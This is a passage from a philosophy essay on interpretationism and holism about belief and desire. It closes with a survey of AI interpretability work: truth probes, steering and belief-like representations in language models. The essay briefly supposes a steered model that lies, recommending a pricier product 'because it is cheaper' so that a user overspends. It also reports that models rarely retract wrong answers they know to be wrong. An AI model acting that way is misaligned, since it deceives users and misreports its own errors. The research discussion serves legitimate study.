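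Williams divides the possible worlds into cells, so that any two worlds in a cell match in everything Karl could perceive or do. New evidence therefore only rules out whole cells. As long as each cell keeps its total credence and average value, Karl's choices stay the same whatever evidence he receives. Lewis exchanged worlds in pairs, but an interpreter could also move all of a cell's credence to a single strange world, or say that Karl has no attitudes to differences within a cell, and so no opinion about the stars beyond how they affect his surroundings.

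Bolker's theorem left Nadia with only one free number because it assumes preferences about every proposition. An actual person's choices cover much less, since nobody can choose whether a fly on Alpha Centauri drops dead. Williams argues that even if God offered someone that choice, she would still have to tell God what she wanted, so her actual act would be speaking or nodding, which takes place inside the bubble.

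The size of the bubble depends on what perception and action include. If someone looking at the night sky perceives the stars themselves, her bubble extends to them, but if she has only patterns of colour and sound to go on, it includes only her own mind. Williams compares this second case to George Berkeley's view that there is nothing outside minds to think about.

The argument also needed a repair, because Lewis's exchange fails under causal decision theory, which he preferred. That theory weights each background condition that an agent can't influence by how likely she thinks it is, whichever act she is considering. In Williams's example, a politician has a credence of 0.98 that the world is ordinary, and 0.02 that there is hellfire everywhere outside her surroundings. Announcing a new tax is worth 10 to her in an ordinary world, and everything is worth −100 if there is hellfire. The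 value of announcing it is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−100) = 7.8. If she is as likely to announce the tax as not, and we exchange only the two worlds in which she does, her credence in hellfire rises to 0.5 and the value of announcing falls to −45. Williams shows that we have to exchange the whole of both background conditions, including the worlds in which she says nothing. The value of announcing is then 7.8 again, but she is almost certain that there is hellfire outside her surroundings.

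The ordinary and bubble interpretations are not just two scales for describing the same beliefs, even if someone tries to convert "there are distant stars" into "everything here is as if there were distant stars". The beliefs they assign differ in truth, since an astronomer who believes in distant galaxies is right and one who believes in a void beyond the solar system is wrong. If there were no fact about which of these she believed, astronomy would hardly have a subject matter.

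### Williams's later reply

One could give up interpretationism and look for another theory of content. Williams considered the alternatives, but says in the Imperfect Cognitions interview *The Nature of Representation* (2015) that he doubted they could explain what fixes the meaning of a word like "of" or the content of very theoretical beliefs. He chose instead to look for the missing constraint, as Lewis's credo recommends.

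In *Reply to Critics*, Williams (2021) defends the answer he gave in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), that the correct interpretation is the one that makes the agent most rational. On his view, rationality includes responding well to reasons as well as being consistent. The politician who believes in hellfire is perfectly consistent, but she has no reason to think that the world changes just beyond the point where she stops looking. The ordinary interpretation makes her more rational, so it is the correct one.

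He uses this idea to explain why natural properties matter, whereas Lewis had added them as a separate requirement. We use general concepts to explain what we observe, and properties like grue explain nothing, so an interpretation that attributed thoughts about them to someone would represent her as worse at responding to evidence. On his view, this also rules out reinterpretations like the one of "Rome". Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, had already applied the approach to morality, to explain why people with different moral outlooks can be talking about the same thing when they call an act wrong.

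Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, thinks Williams needs less than this. Williams already takes the contents of perception from another theory, on which a perceptual state represents whatever it has the function of being caused by. So if perception can represent two things as one metre apart, and thought can take over that content, a person can think about things 200 metres away by putting metres end to end, even if her bubble ends at 100 metres. Chalmers also doubts that good inductive reasoning helps to determine what anyone thinks. He says we can imagine an agent who refuses to learn from experience far more easily than one who rejects the simplest deductions.

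Williams answers the point about distance with a rival relation that matches "one metre apart" for everything a person or her ancestors could have seen or touched, and differs from it only farther away. Whatever detects one relation detects the other, so the function of perception may not decide between them. This seems a good answer, at least until somebody offers a more detailed theory of perception. Chalmers's doubt about induction is less damaging than it looks. We can imagine an agent who won't learn from experience because we know how she would behave. For instance, she would touch the same hot stove every morning. The politician with the hellfire belief behaves like everybody else, and it is much less clear that we can imagine someone who differs from us only in that belief.

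The larger worry is that Williams's theory uses facts about what people have reason to believe and want. As Chalmers points out, anyone who hopes to explain belief and desire in purely physical terms would also have to explain rationality in those terms. Hattiangadi has also argued that Williams's constraint still leaves beliefs and desires underdetermined.

### A trilemma about Karla

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that an interpreter can use decision theory to work out Karla's beliefs and desires from the physical facts about her. They argue that every existing representation theorem leaves her beliefs underdetermined, imposes conditions that real people don't meet, or requires evidence that the interpreter could not have.

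Jeffrey's theory has the first fault. The example in which Karla has a successful career and it snows in either London or Copenhagen shows this clearly only if she cares where it snows. Suppose she would love to see Copenhagen in the snow, so that the Copenhagen combination has a desirability of 2 and the London one a desirability of 1. Her preferences could then fit credences of 0.11 in the London combination and 0.10 in the Copenhagen one, but they could also fit credences of 0.132 and 0.14, which reverse the order.

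Davidson's interpreter also has to work out from Karla's credences which sentences she holds true. This is a problem because no single level of confidence separates those sentences from the rest. She may be almost certain that her lottery ticket will lose and still not quite accept that it will. She may be no more certain that she won't buy a holiday home in the Bahamas next year, yet flatly accept that she won't.

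Savage's theorem avoids the underdetermination by assuming more about Karla, including that she has preferences about acts she knows to be impossible. An economist can treat this as a harmless idealization, but it is a problem for someone who thinks that having beliefs consists in fitting the theory, because people who don't fit it would then have no beliefs.

Other theorems require more evidence instead. Joyce adds a list of which propositions Karla is more confident in than others, and Bradley adds her preferences between conditionals, but neither is visible in her behaviour. Davidson's interpreter can't start by showing her written conditionals and seeing which she would rather have true, because he doesn't yet know which of her words means "if". His test for "not both" leads only to truth-functional words, and Bradley needs an "if" that isn't truth-functional. The interpreter would have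 to interpret "if" later, by charity, which relies on the sentences Karla holds true. He needs her credences to find those sentences, so he can't use the conditionals to find her credences.

This argument is strong against anyone who expects a representation theorem alone to determine the correct interpretation. It is weaker against Lewis, who also appeals to charity. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that an interpreter can't apply charity without first knowing some of Karla's attitudes. This is the circularity charge again, and Elliott's answer, that the interpreter can work everything out together, applies here too.

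Charity might then supply what Jeffrey's theory lacks, since a single known credence in something Nadia is not neutral about fixes all the others. Charity holds only approximately, though. Suppose that, given her past appraisals, any credence in promotion between 0.4 and 0.5 would be reasonable. That range is much narrower than the 0 to 0.9 that her preferences alone allowed. But as her credence in promotion rises from 0.4 to 0.5, her credence in dismissal falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so the surviving interpretations still differ on which she thinks more likely.

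### Does Nadia have a definite opinion?

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson would count this as a failure because they assume there is a fact about which of two such things a person believes more strongly. They allow for some vagueness, such as when someone has no precise degree of belief that it will rain, but they say a correct interpretation would reflect only that vagueness.

The assumption is open to question in Nadia's case. She might be disposed to say "dismissal" whenever anyone asked her which was more likely, to start looking for other jobs, and to be astonished by good news. Those dispositions are physical facts, even if it takes an interpretation to see what they show, and Lewis's interpreter can use all of them. Or she might have no such dispositions, and give one answer on Monday and another on Tuesday, in which case it isn't obvious that she has a definite opinion for the interpreter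 to miss. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson need a case in which her opinion is definite but makes no difference to anything she would do, say or feel, or to what goes on in her brain, and a physicalist has no reason to grant that such cases exist.

An interpretationist who accepts some indeterminacy can therefore say that Nadia definitely believes whatever all the best interpretations agree on. She definitely gives promotion a credence from 0.4 to 0.5 and definitely prefers it to dismissal, but it is indefinite which of the two she thinks more likely. This is also compatible with physicalism, since a physical duplicate's beliefs would be indeterminate in the same way. Daniel Dennett, who thought that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that others can usefully predict by attributing beliefs, went further and accepted that two interpretations can be tied for best with no fact to decide between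 them.

But this answer is believable only when the surviving interpretations are similar. If the kind and cruel interpretations of Karl both survived, he would definitely want to put his banknote in the tin, but there would be no fact about whether he hoped that anyone would eat.

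## Is the holism about evidence or about what beliefs and desires are?

If the police cannot find out which of two identical twins robbed a bank, one of them still robbed it. Someone who says there is no fact about whether Nadia thinks promotion is more likely than dismissal must therefore explain why beliefs are different from robberies. The usual explanation uses three premises to get from how an interpreter discovers beliefs to a claim about what beliefs are.

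- Joint discovery: an interpreter can work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings only together.
- Interpretability: for any being with thoughts, some possible interpreter who knew everything it would do in any circumstances could find out what it believes.
- Constitution: to have a belief is nothing more than to be interpretable as having it.

If interpreters can assign attitudes only together, and having an attitude consists in being interpretable as having it, then what each attitude is depends on the others. Davidson's account of the radical interpreter supports the claim that interpreters must discover attitudes together. Ellis argues in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* that it supports nothing stronger.

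Ellis's example is a view that Quine mocked as the myth of the museum, on which beliefs and meanings are objects that pass across an inner stage. Someone who held this view could agree with Davidson about everything an interpreter has to do. The interpreter can't see the stage, so she must hold belief constant to find meaning, and she will fail unless she treats the speaker as largely rational. If she succeeds, the museum theorist will say that she has correctly described the objects on the stage. Ellis thinks the museum view is confused, but it is consistent with the claim that belief and meaning must be discovered together, so that claim cannot refute it.

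The fact that people often understand one another shows only that some thoughts meet the conditions for interpretation, not that all thoughts do. Similarly, some chairs are comfortable, and a comfortable chair must feel good to sit in, but it doesn't follow that every chair feels good to sit in.

Interpretability would extend those conditions to every thinker. If an interpreter can succeed only with people who are largely rational, and could in principle succeed with anyone, then every thinker is largely rational. Ellis points out that this still would not establish constitution, or show that there is sometimes no fact about what someone believes.

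### Could anyone have thoughts that nobody can find?

Davidson accepted without reservation that all thought can be interpreted, writing that "what we could not interpret is not thought". One reason to agree with him is that beliefs explain behaviour. Even the belief that Van Gogh was a painter would affect what a person did in some circumstances, and an interpreter with a complete record would know about all those circumstances.

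Ellis replies that many combinations of attitudes could produce the same behaviour, and imagines a man whose overriding goal is to deceive anyone who tries to identify his thoughts. Everything he does results from his beliefs and desires, but perhaps no interpreter could recover these from his behaviour, or even discover that he was deceiving her. Davidson held, plausibly, that a speaker who wants people to understand him cannot systematically mislead them about which sentences he holds true, but the deceiver doesn't want people to understand him.

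Davidson also argued that only creatures who communicate can think. A child's belief that there is a table in front of her has many causes, including the light reaching her eyes and, much earlier, the Big Bang. Davidson thought the belief is about the table because the table is the common cause of her response and of somebody else's response to her. He called this triangulation. Ellis objects that Davidson supports this claim by describing how an interpreter would find out what the child is talking about, and so assumes that we can learn about thought in general from facts about interpreters. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, adds that the argument has the odd consequence that if nobody ever overheard a man say "chair", there would be no answer to the question of what he used the word for.

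The deceiver is less of a problem for an interpreter who, like Lewis's, knows every physical fact, because she could compare his brain state with the states that guide more candid people. Interpretability is therefore easier to believe if the evidence includes facts about the brain. But the argument needs interpretability and joint discovery to hold for the same interpreter, and joint discovery is harder to defend for this one. The case for it rests mainly on the limits of choices and speech as evidence, and someone who could look inside the deceiver's head might find his beliefs without first finding his desires.

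### Dennett's patterns

Daniel Dennett gives a different reason for accepting constitution. Suppose we want to predict a chess computer's next move. We could calculate it from the physics of the circuits (the physical stance) or from the machine's design (the design stance), but both methods are far too slow in practice. It is much easier to treat the machine as an opponent that wants to win and ask what move would be sensible, which Dennett calls the intentional stance. He claimed in "True Believers" that being a believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. On this view, having a particular belief consists in having that belief attributed to you by the most predictive interpretation.

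Byrne examines the idea that, as a matter of what "belief" means, a person believes something if and only if an ideal interpreter would say so. For Dennett, this interpreter is an ordinary observer without the usual failings, such as losing concentration or missing a blush. Suppose you are walking alone in a forest and glimpse a rabbit sitting still in the tall grass. You have seen so many rabbits that you show no reaction, and you have forgotten it by the time you get home. For a moment you believed there was a rabbit ahead, but you behaved exactly as you would have if you had missed it. If asked later, you will sincerely say you saw none.

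The ideal interpreter would miss this belief. She could find it only if she knew what you would have done in other circumstances, such as telling a hunter about the rabbit if you had met one a minute later. If we gave her a list of such facts, she would have something no actual interpreter has, and any argument for Dennett's claim that starts from our ordinary practice of interpretation would no longer apply to her.

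Byrne also imagines a believer who gives off rays that confuse anybody who tries to interpret him, and another whose senses are so sharp that he would notice any observer. The second man correctly believes that nobody is watching him, but if an interpreter came to discover this belief, he would notice the interpreter and stop believing it. Claiming only that the interpreter is right whenever he attributes a belief doesn't help, because a man who says there is a cup on the table and reaches for it may think the cup is an illusion and want to hide this from the person who set it up.

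These examples count against giving an interpreter a place in the account of what belief is but not, as Byrne emphasizes, against the view that a person's dispositions to behave settle what the person believes. Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) suggests a version of that view that needs no interpreter. Listing the colours of 1,000 squares in a grid, each black or white, takes 1,000 binary digits. If the squares form regular stripes except for ten smudges, we can state the rule for the stripes and give the position of each smudge in ten digits, so we need only about 100 digits plus the rule. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows some description of the data that is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone finds that description. Beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in what people do, and lapses and slips correspond to the smudges. Two people may find different patterns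 in the same behaviour, each with its own list of exceptions, so Dennett can accept ties between interpretations.

A pattern, such as a set of stripes, exists whether or not anyone looks at it, so confusing rays are no longer a problem. The belief about the rabbit is also part of the pattern if the data include what you would have done. This view gives a better argument for holism about what beliefs are, because a belief makes a description of someone's behaviour shorter only in combination with the desires that lead her to act on it. But the argument now depends on a theory of belief that a museum theorist would reject, rather than on joint discovery.

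Felix, the chess player, is also a problem for the theory, because the description on which he wants to lose is almost as short as the one on which he wants to win. If having a short description makes a pattern real, both patterns are real. Dennett can reject the pattern on which Felix wants to lose, because anyone taking the intentional stance assumes from the start that Felix is fairly rational, but then he is relying on charity as well as on the pattern in Felix's moves.

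### A bank machine and a blow to the head

Decision theorists disagree about a similar step. A representation theorem may supply a credence function and a utility function that fit someone's preferences, but it doesn't follow that these functions describe anything in her mind. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) point out in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic.

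In their main example, Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's credences and utilities while leaving his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain action would put Irene Adler in danger, and he dearly wants her to be in danger, but he still prefers to keep her safe. His preferences still satisfy the theorem's conditions, so the theorem assigns him his old credences and utilities, though he no longer has them.

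One could reply that this isn't possible, because credences and utilities have to fit preferences. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this is an extra assumption, either an empirical claim or a stipulation. The evidence counts against the empirical claim. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could say that they get more pleasure from the first bargain. But if we count every such quirk as part of utility, utility becomes whatever belief doesn't explain about preference, and the claim that people maximize it is trivial.

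Alternatively, we could define "credence" and "utility" as the numbers the theorem supplies. We would then have no reason to think these numbers are the confidence and desire we wanted to understand. Telling people to maximize expected utility would also be pointless, since anyone who had such credences and utilities would already be doing it.

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise finds nothing in the theorems to show that the probabilities they construct are a person's degrees of belief. In *What Are Degrees of Belief?*, Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007) review the main attempts to define degrees of belief in terms of bets or preferences and conclude that they all fail. They suggest treating degree of belief as a primitive notion, which we understand through the theories that use it.

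These objections are strong against anyone who thinks a person's own preferences settle what she believes and desires. They are weaker against Lewis, who could accept the story about Holmes. Holmes is like Lewis's faulty calculator, and can have Moriarty's desires if his brain is in a state that leads most people to act as Moriarty does. But Lewis could not accept that everybody might be like Holmes. If that state never led anyone to endanger people, he would see no reason to call it a desire to endanger them.

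### An inner language

The philosopher Jerry Fodor developed the best-known alternative on which beliefs are separate inner states. He thought that people think in an inner language, Mentalese. To believe that a horse is near is to have a Mentalese sentence with that meaning stored in one way, and to want a horse to be near is to have it stored in another. Bilgrami (1998) explains in *Reference and Naturalism* that, on Fodor's view, the Mentalese word for horse means what it does because horses cause it to occur, and would do so in other circumstances too. This causal link involves no other word, so Fodor can be an atomist, someone who thinks that a thought could have its content without the thinker having any other thoughts. He was even willing to say that a creature could have only one belief.

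If Fodor is right, we have to discover beliefs and desires together because outsiders can see so little. Jay's absence from the party doesn't tell us whether he wants to see Sally, but someone who could read Mentalese could look for the sentence in his brain, much as some researchers now look for beliefs inside AI systems.

Fodor's theory explains how a thought can have its content independently of other thoughts, but something else must make a stored sentence a belief rather than a desire. Block (1998), in *Holism*, gives the example of a lottery. Someone who believes that she will win may test-drive a Ferrari, but someone who merely wants to win will not. The two states differ in what they do in combination with other states. So Fodor could be right about content even if belief and desire can only be defined together.

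Fodor's account of content also has difficulties. A cow seen on a dark night may cause the Mentalese word for horse. If the word means whatever causes it, it means "horse or cow on a dark night", and a thinker who applies it to the cow has made no mistake. Fodor answers that cows cause the word only because horses do, whereas horses would cause it even if cows did not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no proposal of this sort has convincingly separated mistakes from correct uses, and some critics argue that doing so requires bringing in the speaker's other beliefs. It is also hard to see what could cause the word for "unless".

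Bilgrami raises another problem, based on Kripke's Pierre. Pierre thinks that "Londres" is pretty. He moves to an ugly part of London, learns English there, and says that London is not pretty. He still thinks that "Londres" is pretty, because he never realizes that it is the same city. If the meaning of a name is just the thing it stands for, Pierre contradicts himself, although he is perfectly logical. Fodor replies that Pierre has two different words in his head for one city. But a similar puzzle arises with a single name. Someone may hear of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the statesman without realizing that they are the same man. Fodor has to say that this person has two Mentalese words that sound alike. Bilgrami argues that our only reason to count two words is that the person fails to draw certain inferences, so the inferences distinguish the beliefs that Fodor uses the words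 to distinguish.

Fodor could say that the inferences are merely evidence of two words that exist in the brain regardless. But he would then have to accept it if neuroscientists examined the brain and found only one word. Bilgrami says that to rule that out in advance, Fodor would need a perfect match between types of brain state and types of thought, which Fodor doesn't believe in.

### From some connections to all of them

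Fodor thought that anyone who abandons atomism will end up with an extreme holism, which he and Ernest Lepore attack in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992). Suppose that some of the inferences people draw with a word are part of its meaning, such as the inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried". Others, such as the inference from "bachelor" to "dislikes commitment", seem to reflect only what people believe about bachelors. If Quine was right, there is no principled line between the two kinds, so the argument goes that if some inferences are part of the meaning, all of them are. Since "squirrel" is linked to "animal", "animal" to "koala" and "koala" to "Australia", learning something about Australia would then slightly change what a person means by "squirrel".

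If the content of each belief depended on all of a person's other beliefs, no two people would share a belief unless they shared all their beliefs. A woman who decided that dogs are not good pets would not be rejecting what she used to think, because she would now mean something else by "dog". Psychologists could not say that the belief that one is in danger releases adrenaline, since there would be no single belief for different people to share. The principle of charity would also be useless, because Davidson's interpreter begins by assuming that the speaker shares most of the interpreter's beliefs.

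Block thinks the step from some inferences to all of them is a plain fallacy. No principled line divides bald men from men who aren't bald, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. He concedes that people who want to stop at some inferences still need to explain how to choose them.

Ludwig argues that the extreme position contradicts itself. We ordinarily count two beliefs as different only if someone could have one without the other. A person can believe that there are animals without believing that there are giraffes, so these are two beliefs, even if nobody could have the second without the first. The extreme holist says that each of a person's beliefs has its content partly because of every other. Then nobody could have any of that person's beliefs without having all of them, so by the ordinary way of counting, the person has only one belief. But the holist also says a thinker must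 have very many. A holist might answer that we can count beliefs before asking what each one is about, as we can count the knots in a net. Ludwig doubts that anything except content could distinguish one belief from another.

This seems decisive against the extreme doctrine but leaves room for milder ones. Milder holists have mostly replied to Fodor and Lepore that people need only similar beliefs, not identical ones. On this view, you and I mean much the same by "cat" because we both believe that cats are mammals and make good pets. Fodor and Lepore object that this assumes we mean the same by "mammal" and "pet". People's beliefs also aren't always similar. Someone who grew up in Omaha and someone who knows it only as a name on a map share hardly any beliefs about it.

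A common answer is to compare beliefs by when they are true. My belief that cats are mammals and yours are both true if and only if cats are mammals, whatever else each of us thinks about cats. Many who give this answer say that a thought has two aspects, its role in a person's reasoning and its truth conditions. Fodor and Lepore ask what connects the two, and why a thought could not have the role of a thought about water yet refer to the number four. Lewis's constraints provide an answer, since a desire for water makes sense of a thirsty woman's reaching for a glass and a desire for the number four does not.

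Block reports another proposal from Lewis, that a state can count as a certain belief by playing most of the role that defines it. Suppose three inferences are central to the meaning of "if". Someone who accepts the first two and someone who accepts the last two both count as meaning "if", and they can disagree about the rest. As Block notes, the looser definition is also more likely to fit several things. Lewis's proposal therefore lets people share beliefs but risks allowing more rival interpretations.

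Psychological laws may not need shared beliefs. Block's example is the law that, for any goal and any action, a person who wants the goal and believes the action is necessary for it will try to perform the action. This could be true of everyone even if no two people had exactly the same goal. The formula for expected utility is general in the same way.

### Force and mass

Block observes that students of mechanics learn the meanings of "force" and "mass" together, by solving problems, because neither word has a definition in familiar terms. People can still measure both quantities, so defining two quantities together doesn't prevent people from measuring them.

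A single push does leave them undetermined. If a cart accelerates at 2 metres per second per second, Newton's law that force is mass times acceleration allows a force of 2 newtons on a mass of 1 kilogram, or 20 newtons on 10 kilograms. But suppose we attach the same spring, stretched by the same amount, to a second cart, which accelerates at only half the rate. Then

m₁ × 2 = m₂ × 1, so m₂ = 2m₁

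We have compared the two masses without knowing the force, because the force is the same on both sides and cancels. If we choose the first cart as our unit of mass, the second has a mass of 2 and the spring exerts a force of 2. We can check this by fastening the carts together. Their combined mass should be 3, so the spring should accelerate them at two thirds of a metre per second per second.

So two quantities can be defined in terms of each other and still have definite values that anyone can discover. Ludwig's comets, by contrast, involve holistic evidence without any holism in the things themselves. Holism about evidence and holism about nature are therefore independent, and the argument from joint discovery needs constitution, or something like it, to get from the first to the second.

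The comparison also makes the worry about shared beliefs less pressing. Two carts can both have a mass of 2 kilograms even though mass is defined only within a whole theory and different forces may have acted on each cart. Similarly, two people can both believe that it will rain if the same theory of how beliefs work applies to both, even if their other beliefs differ.

Ramsey's method resembles the experiment with the carts. In his test with the bicycle and the umbrella, the unknown difference in value cancels, as the force of the spring does. The Stanford experimenters' later checks served the same purpose as fastening the carts together. Both methods also leave the choice of scale open, but this doesn't matter. Doubling every mass and every force, for example, changes only the units.

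The most important difference is that we can take the spring off one cart and put it on another. Ana's credence in rain is always multiplied by what a dollar is worth to her in the rain, and we can't combine it with what a dollar is worth to her in dry weather. If the spring were welded to one cart, and we could never test either with anything else, force and mass would be as undetermined as her credence is in Savage's theory. Tsakas's proxy avoids this problem only by taking another of her beliefs as given.

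We also have to know the law that connects the two quantities. Mechanics has an exact one, and when a cart moves more slowly than the law predicts, physicists look for friction, which they can measure separately. People follow decision theory only roughly, and an interpreter who wants to set their mistakes aside has to rely, as Davidson found, on her own standards of what is reasonable. Physicists don't need such standards, because a cart's motion is neither reasonable nor unreasonable. Credences also differ from masses in having content, so we learn nothing from a credence of one half until we know what the person half believes.

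These differences make minds harder to measure than carts, but they don't show that there is nothing to measure. Physicists trust their values for force and mass partly because balances, springs and collisions all give consistent results. If evidence from inside the head were consistent with evidence from choices and speech, we would have similar grounds for saying what Nadia really believes, even if belief and desire can't be defined independently of each other.

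## Can looking inside an AI system separate its beliefs from its goals?

Researchers can record every number an AI system computes, change any of them, and run the system again from exactly the same starting point. They can't do this with Nadia's brain, or read off from it how likely she thinks promotion is. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes using this access for what he calls computational interpretation. Where Lewis asked how to work out Karl's attitudes from the physical facts about him, Chalmers asks how to work out a system's attitudes from its computational facts, meaning its structure, present activity, inputs, outputs and history, with help from facts about its surroundings where they matter.

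He would like someone to build a thought logger, a program that keeps a running list of another system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. A complete log is probably impossible, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. The logger would therefore have to record only the active or most important attitudes.

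Each entry must specify an attitude as well as a content. If researchers found that a system was representing an earthquake, they would still want to know whether it believed that one had happened or had the goal of causing one. Chalmers uses "belief" and "goal" loosely enough that even a thermostat has both, since it represents the current temperature and has a target. This lets him set aside whether AI systems have minds.

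### How a probe learns to read activity

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, and revises this list through dozens of layers before giving a probability for every possible next token. A probe is a small separate program that sees only the activations and has to guess something from them. To train one to detect truth, researchers run the model on many sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of France", save the activations x₁, x₂, … for each, and label each sentence true or false. The simplest kind of probe then computes

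score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

and guesses "true" if the score is positive. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the guesses match the labels as well as possible. The weights pick out a direction in the space of possible activations, and the researchers check whether it also separates true from false in sentences that the probe has not seen.

Researchers supply the labels, so they can train a probe only where they already know the answers. In a board game, the answers are easy to know. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of Othello moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Using probes, the researchers could tell from the model's activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

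That shows the information is there, but not that the model uses it. The probe might have computed the position from a record of the moves in the activity. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activity so that the probe would classify a square as a different colour, and the model then predicted moves that suited the altered board.

Chalmers thinks probes work for belief-like states but sees no obvious way to extend them to goals without independent information about goals. When a model is trained on a board game, researchers can use the actual board to label where the pieces are, but they have no comparable source of labels for what a system wants. They could infer its goals from its choices and use those as labels, but its choices also depend on its beliefs.

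Even for beliefs, researchers have to decide which contents to look for. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that Othello probes gave very different results when researchers described occupied squares as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. "Black" and "belonging to the player about to move" apply to the same squares when it is Black's turn, but not when it is White's. As with Omar's water and H₂O, an interpreter has to choose between descriptions that fit the same things.

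### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) note in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the usual ways of measuring credence don't work on a language model, because it can't receive the payments a scoring rule specifies and might not care about money if it could. They propose looking inside the model for something that marks sentences as true or false, and calling it belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions.

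| Condition | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about questions to which the model should know the answers |
| Coherence | It is consistent when the wording changes and when "not" and "and" combine sentences |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding it works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers |
| Use | The model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, to work out what to output |

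Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that their accuracy requirement is a version of charity. Lewis would have asked what it is reasonable to believe after reading the model's training data. Herrmann and Levinstein ask what is true instead, because truth is easier to test and does more to explain why the model performs well. But they can test for truth only on settled questions, where the true claims are also the ones that scientists accept and that are easy to verify online, so a probe with perfect accuracy could have learned to detect any of these three properties.

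The choice also affects what we count as a mistake. Suppose a model has picked up a popular myth from its training data. If researchers label the myth false and their probe classifies it as true, they may conclude that the probe is faulty, even though it has correctly detected the model's false belief. They would be like the interpreter who always reads his companion's words so that the companion is right about the boat.

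The condition of use involves assumptions about goals. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a user who wants to save money asks whether to buy a $50 record player or a $75 one. The model recommends the $50 one because it is cheaper. Researchers then shift the model's internal activity for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the $75 one "because it is cheaper", they have some evidence that it was using that representation as a belief.

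They have this evidence only if the model is trying to save the user money. An intervention that gave the model the goal of making the user overspend, without changing its arithmetic, would also produce a recommendation to buy the $75 player, and "because it is cheaper" would then be a lie. The new recommendation fits two opposite explanations, as Jay's absence from the party did. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves make the general point that a system that wants to tell the truth and one that wants to deceive will both do better with more true beliefs, but will behave quite differently. They add that nobody understands a model's overall algorithm well enough to test use across all the tasks it can do.

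### Truth probes since the negation failures

The first truth probes did badly on coherence. Azaria and Mitchell trained theirs in 2023 on sentences without negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after they also trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

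Later work by Bürger and colleagues, which Friedman and Duede describe, suggests why. They found two directions in a model's activity that carry information about truth, one general and one that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. In a simplified version, let t be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, let s be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one, and suppose that a probe picks up both directions, with strengths g and h. Its score is then

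g × t + h × s × t

For affirmative sentences this equals (g + h) × t, which always has the right sign. For negated ones it equals (g − h) × t. If g and h are about equal, the probe does no better than chance on negated sentences, and if h is larger, it labels true ones false and false ones true. Researchers can isolate the general direction by training on both kinds of sentence. Bürger and colleagues found that this direction also works on new statements and unfamiliar topics. More capable models tend to have more consistent truth directions, especially for negated sentences.

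Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. They placed linear probes on the residual stream, which is the running vector that every layer adds to, and on single attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and steering them by adding a probe's direction to their activity reliably changed what they did. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that stayed the same across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for individual heads, and they conclude that the results support attributing attitudes to language models on some philosophical accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, which roughly requires only that a state play a belief's basic role.

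This is a much stronger case than anyone had in 2023, although moderate coherence is a real weakness in a supposed belief. The four conditions also don't include a check on goals, so a direction could meet them all even if steering along it changed the model's goals as well as its beliefs.

Another experiment gives better evidence that such probes detect what a model takes to be true, and not just what is true. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) examines when models retract wrong answers, which they rarely do even when they know enough to correct themselves. Probes tended to classify the answers a model stood by as ones it believed correct and the answers it retracted as ones it believed incorrect, even when this disagreed with the facts. Steering the representation that the probes detected changed whether the model retracted. This is what we would expect if that representation were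 a belief, but the steering could instead have changed how willing the model was to admit mistakes.

A thought log should also include credences, which are harder to find than plain beliefs. *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey by Millière and Buckner (2026), reports an argument by Keeling and Street that one can't simply treat a model's output probabilities as its credences, because those probabilities belong to strings of words and credences belong to propositions. A model might give "Paris" a low probability as the next word only because it was about to write "the city of Paris".

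*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) addresses a related problem, how to separate a model's beliefs from the predictions they lead to. The researchers looked for a part of the model's activity that encodes its estimate of the hidden state of whatever is producing a sequence, and altered it. This estimate also determines what the model expects next, so any effect might have come from the changed expectation alone. The researchers therefore steered in directions that changed the estimate but preserved the prediction of the next symbol. For example, suppose a sequence comes from one of three machines, two of which are equally likely to print an A next but behave differently later. Moving credence from one of these two to the other changes the estimate without changing the prediction. Steering in such directions still had a distinctive effect on the model's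 representations. Separating beliefs from goals would likewise require changing one while holding the other fixed.

### Believing and accepting

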